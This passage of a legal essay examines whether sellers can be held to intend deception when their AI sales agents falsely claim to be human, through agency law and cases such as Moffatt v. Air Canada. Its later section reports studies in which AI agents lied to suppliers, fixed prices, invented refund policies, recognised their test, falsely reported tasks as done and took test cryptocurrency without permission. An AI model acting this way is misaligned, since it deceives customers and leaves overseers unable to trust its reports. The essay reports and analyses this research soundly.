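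Persona design is the main evidence in variant (B). A human first name is weak evidence, because companies give such names to products that nobody mistakes for people. A realistic photograph is better evidence, and an invented home town or artificial typing delays would be better still, because they have little apparent purpose if the customer is supposed to know that the agent is a bot. The seller will answer that it wanted the agent to seem friendly. Without further evidence, (B) might support an inference that the seller wanted customers to mistake the bot for a person, but it does not prove that the seller's purpose was to deceive them about the offer, unless the persona includes false claims about the product.

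Sales tests can be more damaging than either. Online sellers routinely compare two versions of a page to see which gets a larger share of visitors to buy. Suppose 4 percent of customers subscribe when the agent discloses that it is a bot and 6 percent when it does not. Over 100,000 chats, leaving out the disclosure yields 2,000 more subscriptions. A manager who sees those figures and switches the disclosure off has chosen concealment because it increases sales. Running the test is innocent in itself, since a company may want to know how many sales it loses by disclosing and then disclose anyway. And if software compares the versions and switches to the winner automatically, no human has made the choice, so the plaintiff must still show that a human intended the deception.

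Complaints matter because of how the seller responds to them. Just Security compares two federal prosecutions of companies that served criminals. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements and coached the advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

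They gave no reason for dropping it, so the case is weak authority, and it concerned help for other people's crimes. Still, the comparison suggests that carrying on after a warning is weaker evidence of purpose than shaping the business around the wrongdoing. A seller that does nothing about complaints of false answers may be lazy, but its position is much worse if it looks at the sales figures and tells its engineers to leave the agent alone.

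Even then, the timing limits what the plaintiff can prove, because an intent formed while the agent is running covers only the chats that follow. If the seller in (C) decided halfway through the month to keep the lies because they helped sales, and the chats were evenly spread, its intent would cover 300 of the 600 false claims to be human and 100 of the 200 that came with an invented deadline. A seller that showed no surprise at the complaints may have expected the lies all along, so its later conduct is some evidence of its earlier state of mind, but it is not a substitute for intent at that earlier time.

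### The humanities grants that ChatGPT sorted

Courts have had few chances to consider a defendant who blames the software. Colleen McMahon (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan, gave the most detailed treatment so far in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, decided on May 7. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the Endowment, a federal agency that funds research and public projects in the humanities. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office under the president, and had no background in grants or the humanities.

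The Endowment's staff had already rated its grants by whether they were connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI. Fox pasted the short description of each grant they had rated as unconnected into ChatGPT. He began his prompt with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT marked a whaling museum, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI. Fox copied the explanations into the spreadsheets from which he and Cavanaugh made the final list. The Endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, asked Fox to spare some of the grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

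The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and held that the two were not distinct actors. Officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and the discrimination lay in the test, which singled out grants for the ideas they seemed to express. The lack of human review further weakened the government's case. Fox had called the answers an "intermediary step", but nobody could identify a case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and kept a grant, so he could not present the decisions as his own independent judgment.

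The law firm Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* draws from this the general principle that nobody can pick a tool for a job and then blame the tool for the result. It advises companies to expect the same treatment. That seems right as a prediction that courts will treat an AI system's output as the act of the company that deployed it. A seller is unlikely to persuade a judge that its AI sales agent was an unrelated third party.

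The decision is less useful for proving purpose, as its two constitutional holdings show. The free-speech holding rested on what Fox and Cavanaugh were deliberately trying to do. McMahon found evidence of this aim in the prompt, their testimony and the office's public boast that it had cancelled DEI grants. This resembles variant (A), where the instruction itself reveals the aim.

The equal-protection holding looks more like (C). Fox's prompt did not mention race, but ChatGPT often marked a grant as DEI because the project concerned Black, Jewish or Asian American people. McMahon treated those classifications as the government's own, noting that Fox had done nothing to prevent them. A plaintiff suing the seller in (C) would want to cite that passage, but the Constitution requires a government to justify sorting people by race whatever its officials' motives were. McMahon could therefore attribute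 the sorting to the government without first finding a racial purpose, although Fox's testimony endorsing some of the results came close to showing one. Under section 17941, a court would have to find an intent to mislead.

The facts also differ because Fox saw ChatGPT's answers before he acted on them, and McMahon said that officials had "adopted" the output. The seller's agent sends its messages straight to the customer, so no employee adopts them. The plaintiff could reply that the seller adopted the messages in advance by letting the agent send them unchecked. That is a fair argument for treating the messages as the seller's statements, but a poor one for finding that the seller meant to deceive anyone, since the seller didn't know their content.

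McMahon also wrote only that the classifications were the government's own "for constitutional purposes". The constitutional rules she applied restrain governments, not private sellers, and a New York trial judge's ruling does not bind California courts. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed on July 6, 2026, and lists the case as ongoing in late August.

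How the evidence came out may matter more to private plaintiffs than the constitutional reasoning. The government first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more, including the prompt and the answers. A plaintiff suing the subscription seller would demand the same kinds of records. In variant (A), these would include an instruction to lie. In variant (C), they would include an instruction to maximise sales and 600 false answers, but no evidence that anyone at the company wanted those answers.

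## Why software is not a legal agent, and what follows

The plaintiff's difficulty in variant (C) would rarely arise with a human sales force. If a salesman lies to win a sale, his employer is usually liable even if no manager knew, because agency law imputes his conduct and much of his state of mind to the company. The plaintiff might therefore argue that the AI agent is the seller's salesman and that the seller is liable for its lies in the same way.

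### How a salesman's lie becomes his employer's

English law has long held merchants liable for deceit by their human salesmen. In *Hern v Nichols*, a case from around 1700, a merchant's overseas representative deceived a buyer, who paid for one kind of silk and received another. Chief Justice Holt held the merchant liable even though he had deceived nobody himself. Holt reasoned that somebody had to lose by the deceit, and that it should be the man who had trusted the deceiver rather than a stranger. He added that the merchant was answerable in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

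In modern American law, the first question is whether one person is another's legal agent. Under the American Law Institute's definition, both sides must assent and the principal must have control over the agent. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by the law professor Deborah DeMott, illustrates the control requirement with *Batzel v. Smith* (2003). A company had paid $8,000 to sponsor a website, and a woman sued the company over a message on the site that accused her of owning looted paintings. The judges agreed that the site's operator was not the company's agent, because the company had no right to control what he published. Hoping to benefit from his work did not make the company his principal.

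If the agent is an employee, the employer is liable for wrongs the employee commits within the scope of the job. The American Law Institute excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A salesman who invents a deadline to close a sale is serving his employer's purpose, so the employer is liable even if the staff handbook prohibits lying. If he used the company's chat window to sell his own forged concert tickets, that conduct would be harder to fit within the scope of his job.

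The law also treats the employer as knowing what the salesman knows. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement* imputes to a principal any fact that an agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. A salesman has to tell customers when an offer ends, so if he knows the date, the company legally knows it too.

Section 5.04 makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal, such as a bookkeeper who is stealing from the firm. This narrow exception requires the agent to intend to act solely for himself or someone else, so it doesn't cover a salesman who lies to earn commission on the company's own product. It also doesn't apply when an outsider dealt with the company in good faith and needs protection, or when the company knowingly keeps the benefit.

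Courts can impute purposes as well as knowledge. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railroad's managers had illegally refunded part of the freight charges on sugar. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the railroad's own conviction and saw no good reason why a company should not be charged with the "knowledge and purposes" of agents acting within their authority. Holt was not willing to go this far, but a plaintiff needs this kind of imputation when a claim requires intent.

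A company sued under the bot law might dispute even vicarious liability. Plaintiffs have to enforce that law through the Unfair Competition Law, and a California appeals court wrote in *Emery v. Visa* (2002) that vicarious liability does not apply to claims under that statute. But the plaintiff in *Emery* sought to hold a card network liable for merchants it did not control. In *People v. JTH Tax* (2013), another California appeals court held a tax-preparation franchisor liable under the same statute for its franchisees' misleading advertisements. *Emery* is therefore unlikely to protect a company from liability for lies told by its own sales staff.

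### Why a program cannot take the salesman's place

Under a comment on the *Restatement*'s definitions, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is instead an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it. DeMott, who was the *Restatement*'s Reporter (chief drafter), explains that both roles require a person, meaning a human being, a company, a government or some other body that can hold rights and owe obligations. She classes computer programs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines.

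An agent needs little intelligence but must be able to owe duties to others. A child with minimal ability can be an agent, and can even bind an adult to a contract that the child could not make for himself. Software cannot owe duties, even if it reasons better than the child. An AI model can produce the words "I agree to act for you", but nobody can hold it to them. The comment, written in 2006, describes the law "at present". That wording left room for the law to change, but it has not yet done so.

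Treating software as a tool is in one way harsher on the deployer than treating it as an employee. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that the employee was on what lawyers call a "frolic of his own". DeMott rejects this defence for software, even when a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected. The seller in variant (D) told its agent to disclose that it was a bot, but cannot disown the 600 false answers because the agent disobeyed.

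Those answers are therefore the seller's statements in all four variants. But when an employee lies, a court can impute both the false statement and the employee's state of mind to the employer. With a tool, it can impute only the statement. The innocent-instrument rule has the same limit, since it imputes the instrument's act but no intent to the person using it. The lack of intent doesn't matter when a customer sues over a contract or over carelessness, because neither claim requires an intent to deceive. It does matter under section 17941, where intent is an essential element that the plaintiff would be missing.

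Agency law still applies to the humans who work on the software. In variant (A), a person must have written the instruction to deny being a bot. If that person was a sales manager, a court can treat the manager's purpose as the company's.

The same could be true of an outside consultant who works under the seller's control to configure the agent. Suppose the seller pays him a percentage of sales, and he adds the instruction without telling anyone. He is acting partly for the seller, so the exception for adverse agents would not apply, and the company could acquire an intent to mislead even though all its employees were honest. But imputation requires a human with a deceptive purpose, and in variant (C) the person who wrote "maximise sales" may not have had one.

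### "Electronic agents" in contract law

Some American statutes use the word "agent" for software. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a template that California and most other states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond "without review or action by an individual". That definition fits the seller's unread chats well. However, DeMott points out that the act's definition of a "person" does not include electronic agents, and its official commentary calls them machines and tools of their users. She reads the federal act on electronic signatures the same way.

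These statutes do not let people escape a contract merely because a machine made it. Under section 14 of the uniform act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. A customer who subscribes in one of the unread chats can therefore have a binding contract with the seller.

The commentary on section 14 also explains that the intention needed for a contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine". A plaintiff could quote this against the seller, and it supports the argument in variant (A), where the deception is in the instructions. Its support is much weaker in variant (C). Opening an automated shop plainly shows that the owner wants to make contracts with whoever comes in, and contract law judges intention mostly by outward appearances anyway. But opening the shop does not show in the same way that the owner wants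 to deceive the customers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund within a week. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

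Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

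Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that the customer reasonably relied on. The claim could succeed even if nobody at Air Canada knew the answer was wrong. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, but Rivers still found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

In a message to a lawyers' mailing list, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. That criticism is fair, but the result is hard to fault. In the running example, a customer who paid more because of an invented deadline might bring a similar claim in any of the four variants. Under section 17941, the same evidence would prove that the seller made a false statement but not why it did so.

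### The programmer's knowledge in a Singapore trading case

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is more useful on intent, because the dispute depended on what somebody knew when software did the trading. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies with a program written by its owner, Maxime Boonen. According to Quimbee's summary of the trial decision, *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he had included "deep prices" to protect the company in uncertain markets. In April 2017 a fault at the Quoine exchange cut it off from outside price data, and B2C2's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had known it, which would have made the contracts void.

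No human at either company knew about the trades as they happened. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was that of Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program. The program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace a trade to the person who wrote the rule behind it. They asked whether Boonen had written the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept its offers, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. They found that he was not, so Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented, preferring to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of such prices.

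Two parts of the majority's reasoning would help a plaintiff under the bot law. The judges considered the programmer's knowledge from programming until the contract was formed, so someone who learned of a mistake later and left the program running to exploit it could not plead ignorance. This supports the view that a seller's intent can begin after launch. The judges also thought it was enough for the programmer to contemplate a type of mistake, since "programmers are not expected to be prophets". By the same reasoning, the person who wrote the instruction in variant (A) intended a type of lie and did not need to foresee any particular chat.

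The reasoning depends on the program being deterministic, so it does not transfer to variant (C), where the seller's AI agent gives different answers to essentially the same question. One of the agent's lies can be traced to a sales target and to the training of a model that another company may have built, but not to a person who decided that the agent should lie. In variant (D), the seller learned about the type of lie from the test results but had not designed the agent to take advantage of it. *Quoine* was also a contract case decided under Singapore law, so a Californian judge could treat it only as persuasive authority.

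### The software vendor as agent

An American court has used agency law against Workday, a company that supplies AI software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

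The federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent because employers had allegedly given it part of the job of choosing whom to hire. It didn't matter that Workday did this work with AI rather than human reviewers. Lin was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true.

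Lin called the defendant, Workday, an agent, and Workday is a company that can owe duties and pay damages. She did not call the software a legal agent, even though her reference to delegating functions to "an automated agent" might suggest that she regarded it as one.

At the hearing, Lin raised a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it do not know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the rejections to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for it, although the vendor had acted deliberately. Agency law closes this gap by making the vendor a defendant. Lin did not use it to impute intent to the employers, and if the vendor had also been ignorant, nobody would have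 had the intent to discriminate.

According to Midpage's summary of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim and let the claims based on agency proceed. The agency theory therefore survived in a case that no longer required proof of intent, because the remaining claim was one of disparate impact, which concerns a practice's unequal effects.

### The UK statement of July 2026

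English lawyers have reached similar conclusions with fewer cases to go on. On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group supported by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It mainly concerns harm that nobody set out to cause. It does not bind any court, but judges are likely to consult it.

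The drafters hold that one person can be vicariously liable only for a wrong for which another legal person is liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so no one can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent misuse of AI, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. The statement also covers a few duties that the law does not allow anyone to delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. A hospital could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. An online seller probably owes its customers no comparable duty.

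Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the drafters also considered deceit by chatbot. They concluded that, to be liable, the developer or user must have intended the false output or been reckless about whether it was true, and must also have intended somebody to believe it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that no human has to review the particular message, as long as humans were sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment.

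This statement is the most direct answer so far to the problem of unread messages, though it comes from practising lawyers, not a judge. Under it, the seller in variant (A) would be liable for deceit in England if a customer relied on the lie and lost money. In the other variants, an English plaintiff could try to prove recklessness. Section 17941 does not offer recklessness as an alternative, so the statement better supports looking at the deployer's choices than lowering the mental state a Californian plaintiff must prove.

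### Proposals to extend agency law

Several scholars nevertheless think agency law has more to offer. *AI agent agency* attributes the law's appeal to how these systems behave. They talk to people in ordinary language, plan in several steps, call on other software and persist over time. A human assistant who did all that would be somebody's agent.

Anat Lior uses the analogy most directly in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She compares several analogies for AI systems, including products and animals, and argues that the employer-employee relationship fits best. She would therefore apply *respondeat superior*, an employer's vicarious liability, and hold the people behind an AI system strictly liable for the accidents it causes. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also considers it plausible that courts could extend the rule to AI agents that act for designers or users. The UK drafters disagree,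 at least for English law as it stands.

When an accident has no human wrongdoer, a court or legislature could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless, since carelessness is largely a matter of outward conduct. But whether a human who wrote "this offer ends tonight" would have been lying depends on what that human knew and wanted. Lior's proposal of strict liability avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the deployer's fault. A deceived customer could recover compensation under it, but it would not establish the intent that section 17941 requires.

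In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems. He gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are allowed, when the agent should report back or whether it may delegate the work. Agency law has long dealt with such questions for human agents. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants. A salesman told to maximise sales could hardly believe in good faith that this included fraud. When the agent is software, a court may have no such belief to assess.

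Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make AI agents more visible and rules about who is liable. Better records could help a plaintiff find a deceptive instruction and use it as evidence of a human's intent, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that intent.

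Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more sceptical of applying the law directly. They use it as a specification that tells engineers which harms to avoid and which goals to meet. Limits on which outside systems an AI agent can reach serve some of the same purposes as limits on a human agent's authority, and training could teach it to avoid conflicts of interest. They criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties with whom agents deal. This criticism is relevant to the deceived customers in the running example, who are third parties. But the proposal is about building better software, and would not supply a missing intent or create liability without fault.

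Desai and Riedl also fear that treating software as a human agent could lead to legal personhood for software, which could shield the companies that use it from liability. Air Canada's argument shows that this fear has some basis. However, Lior's version of the analogy would hold the people behind the system liable, so the danger comes from making the software responsible in their place, not from the analogy itself.

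Employer liability works largely by giving the employer a reason to prevent wrongs, and the deployer of an AI agent can do so by rewriting its instructions or switching it off. The common objection that software cannot be deterred, because it has no money to lose and no job to protect, is a good reason not to sue the software but a weak reason to spare the deployer. Agency law also has rules for agents with several principals and for agents who appoint subagents. This weakens another common objection, that agency is a relationship between two parties, whereas an AI agent may depend on a model developer, a platform and a deployer. The more serious difficulty is deciding which of these companies had enough control to be a principal.

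Samir Chopra and Laurence White come closest to supplying a mental state. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), they argue that the law could treat a program as a legal agent and attribute knowledge to it. Roughly, a program would know a fact if it could readily access the information and use it in its work. A court could then impute that knowledge to the deployer, as it imputes a human agent's knowledge to the principal. If the seller's records showed that the offer had no end date and the AI agent could consult them, the court could treat the seller as knowing that "this offer ends tonight" was false, even if no employee had read the message.

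That would be a large change, and it would still not be enough under California's bot law, which requires purpose, not just knowledge. A court could also impute a purpose, on the theory that the AI agent lied in order to sell. But section 17941 requires intent on the part of the person who uses the bot, not the bot itself. If the bot's own apparent purpose were enough, a deployer could be found to intend to mislead even in variant (D), where it had told the bot to disclose. That would come close to liability without fault, under a statute that the legislature deliberately limited to people who mean to deceive.

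## How often AI agents deceive without being told to

If agency law cannot supply the missing intent, the plaintiff has to rely on what people at the company knew. A seller that had good reason to expect honest answers is in a different position from one that knew agents with sales targets often lie. Most measurements of how often agents deceive people come from simulated businesses, in which researchers give an AI agent a goal without telling it whether deception is allowed.

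### A vending business with no rules of conduct

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in business settings, to have 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. Much like the seller in variant (C), the researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

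Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, or by inventing company policies against returns. When four agents shared a market, some fixed prices by email, and three of them named their cartel the Bay Street Triumvirate. The simulation also charged agents for the computing they used to reason. In the logs, agents went from deciding refunds carefully to dismissing most requests, often without reviewing them. A real deployer that capped its agent's computing budget might accidentally cause something similar.

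Soltes told the Gazette that this misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to increase profits. The working paper supports this with examples but does not measure how often each model misbehaved.

### What the agents' reasoning showed

Li, Acquisti and colleagues did measure it, using the same simulation, in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (August 2026). They examined 2,583 emails that agents built on 13 models sent to one another while running competing businesses. The agents were told to run the business profitably, and their instructions did not mention deception. An AI classifier labelled each email, and ordinary software checked its factual claims against the simulation's records. A second AI classifier then read the reasoning that preceded the email.

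The researchers classed 12.6 percent of the emails as "misaligned", a category that covers false factual claims, manipulation, price-fixing and threats. They classed 8.2 percent of all emails as false factual claims. The misaligned share ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent across models, but some models sent very few emails, so the ranking is unreliable. Every model sent at least one misaligned email in at least half of its runs.

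There is much less evidence that the agents deceived deliberately. Reasoning was available for 218 of the misaligned emails, and it confirmed the intent in 33 of them, mostly proposals to fix prices, but in none of the 131 emails with false factual claims. However, the classifier also found 69 emails, 2.7 percent of the total, that had seemed harmless but followed reasoning that showed knowing misrepresentation.

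Many of the false claims may therefore be mistakes, but the agents had the information to avoid them. They could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against a bank record, and in 73 percent of those cases the agent had read the record within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out intent behind the false claims. Soltes's account is less cautious, although Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, co-wrote both papers. The cautious view seems better supported for false statements, while Soltes's description fits the price-fixing.

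The classification has known weaknesses. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand, and the classifier gave the same broad label to 92 percent of them, but it identified only 57 percent of the emails the researcher considered misaligned, so it probably undercounts them. When the team repeated the whole process with AI models from two other companies, the overall rates were 11.5 and 10.4 percent. The number of harmless-looking emails with deceptive reasoning varied more, at 91 and 131 compared with the original 69. All three classifiers received only summaries of the agents' reasoning, which may omit an intent to deceive.

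An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the other side had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high if the agent was short of stock, although the second result weakened under the other classifiers. These are correlations, but they suggest that a deployer who tests an agent only in easy conversations with friendly colleagues could miss some deception.

### Newer models and stronger instructions

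Andon Labs has repeated the simulation with newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned more than its competitors but broke 11 agreements with them, as Vending Times (2026) reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers.

Two months later, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, each in six solo runs and four shared ones. All three lied to suppliers, according to *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the lower price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the figure on purpose.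 Meeting the first criterion is weaker evidence of deliberate deception, because agents in the email study often misstated payments soon after reading the correct record.

The results vary widely between related models. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its shared games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made the most money, with an average final balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. A seller that switches its agent to another model therefore can't rely on tests of the previous one. Astra's success also helps the seller in variant (C), who can argue that telling an agent to make a profit doesn't amount to telling it to lie.

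The wording of the instructions complicates that argument. Andon Labs has told models in the solo simulation to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, which is closer to "maximise sales, whatever it takes" than to the plain instruction in (C). In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI asked six AI assistants to recover £350 for a cancelled train after the claims deadline, with an instruction that included "I don't care what it takes" (TechRadar, *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*). Gemini 3.8 Flash told the passenger's bank that she was overseas, and later that she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. Fable 5.1 wrongly blamed her mother's illness for the late claim. GPT-6 Astra asked the rail regulator for guidance and contacted free legal clinics. Vals AI ran each model only once, so the test shows that such lies are possible but not how often they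 happen.

### Claims to be human

The vending studies mostly measure lies about business facts. In the email study, 84.5 percent of the false claims concerned past payments or deliveries, so at most 15.5 percent could have been about whether the sender was human. In the running example, all 600 false answers are about identity.

The evidence on that kind of lie is mainly individual cases. In 2024, *WIRED* tested a phone agent from Bland AI. The agent claimed to be human when told to, and in later tests it did so without being told. Those tests are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since replaced the models of that period. The Meta chatbots that denied being AI were playing celebrities, so they are closer to variant (B).

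An agent with a human name may also tell the truth about being an AI. Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, runs a real shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. It interviewed applicants for jobs at the shop by video call with its camera off. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that when one applicant remarked that he could not see a face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had none. None of these cases shows how often an ordinary sales agent would deny being a bot. The 12 percent in the running example is an assumption, and a real agent's rate could be far lower or higher.

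### Incidents outside the simulations

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) examines misbehaviour in ordinary use, based on more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that people had posted on X. It identifies 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 of "scheming", meaning that an AI system covertly pursues a goal its developer or deployer does not share, or of related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. In some of the incidents, the AI system lied to users.

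Dividing 698 by 183,000 gives about 0.4 percent, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents deceive people. The researchers searched for posts that used words associated with scheming, and people are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one. Many of the transcripts were screenshots, which are easier to fake than links to the original chat. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but growing use of AI agents might explain much of it. The collection is better evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories than of how common it is.

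Agents also mislead the people who run them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Taglicht and colleagues gave agents email accounts and other tools in a live laboratory, and found that some reported tasks as finished when they were not. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during training, took test cryptocurrency with no monetary value from a wallet it had no permission to use, and left this out of its account of the work. An agent's own reports are therefore not enough to show a seller that the agent is honest with customers.

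### General and specific notice

All this evidence is relevant to notice, meaning the information a deployer had about a risk. General notice is information about a whole type of product. By August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) was warning ordinary readers that an agent with a goal may decide that deception is worthwhile. A company that launched a sales agent after that could hardly claim that the risk was unknown. Specific notice is information about the deployer's own agent, and comes mainly from the deployer's tests, records and customer complaints. The distinction matters when a court asks whether the deployer was reckless.

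Developers' safety reports fall between the two, because they describe a particular model but not the product a business builds on it. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A seller using one of those models would have a reason to check what its agent leaves out, but would not yet know whether the agent misleads customers.

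The simulated rates cannot fill that gap. The 12.6 percent from the email study is not a sound basis for predicting how often a subscription seller's agent will deceive customers. The agents in that study wrote to competing AI agents, often about stock and payments, and the figure includes price-fixing. A seller's agent talks to human customers about one product, probably with more detailed instructions, and may run on a model the researchers didn't test.

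Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had realised it was in the vending simulation and remembered details from the paper describing it. According to the Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. Such a model might lie less because it suspects it is being graded, or more because it treats the simulation as a game, so the simulated rate of deception could be too low or too high.

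Petersson himself told PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that simulations don't capture how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure. When an older Claude model ran a small real-world shop, it sold goods at a loss and let employees talk it into discounts.

A deployer can learn much more from a small test of its own if it asks the agent a question the agent might answer with a lie. Suppose staff at the seller in the running example asked the agent 25 times, in separate chats, whether it was human. If the agent lied in 12 percent of its answers, independently each time, the staff would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one lie. If they instead held 100 ordinary practice chats and raised the question only as often as real customers do, the chance would be about 45 percent. Finding no lies in the second test would therefore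 be weak evidence that the agent was honest.

Complaints are a less reliable warning, because a customer who believes the agent is human has no reason to complain. But a complaint concerns the deployer's own agent, and the deployer then has to decide whether to keep it running. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a person who let a coding agent work with very little guidance. The agent published an article attacking the blog's author, and its operator left it running for another six days without explaining why. That case did not involve a sale, but the article gave the operator a chance to learn what this particular agent would do.

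Software can also give specific notice when no human reads the conversations. According to News Anyway, Andon Labs has a system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. In variant (D), such a system could have flagged the 600 false answers, because the seller had told its agent to disclose that it was a bot. In variant (C), it might have flagged none of them, because an instruction to maximise sales contains no rule against lying.

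## Recklessness and willful blindness when nobody reads the messages

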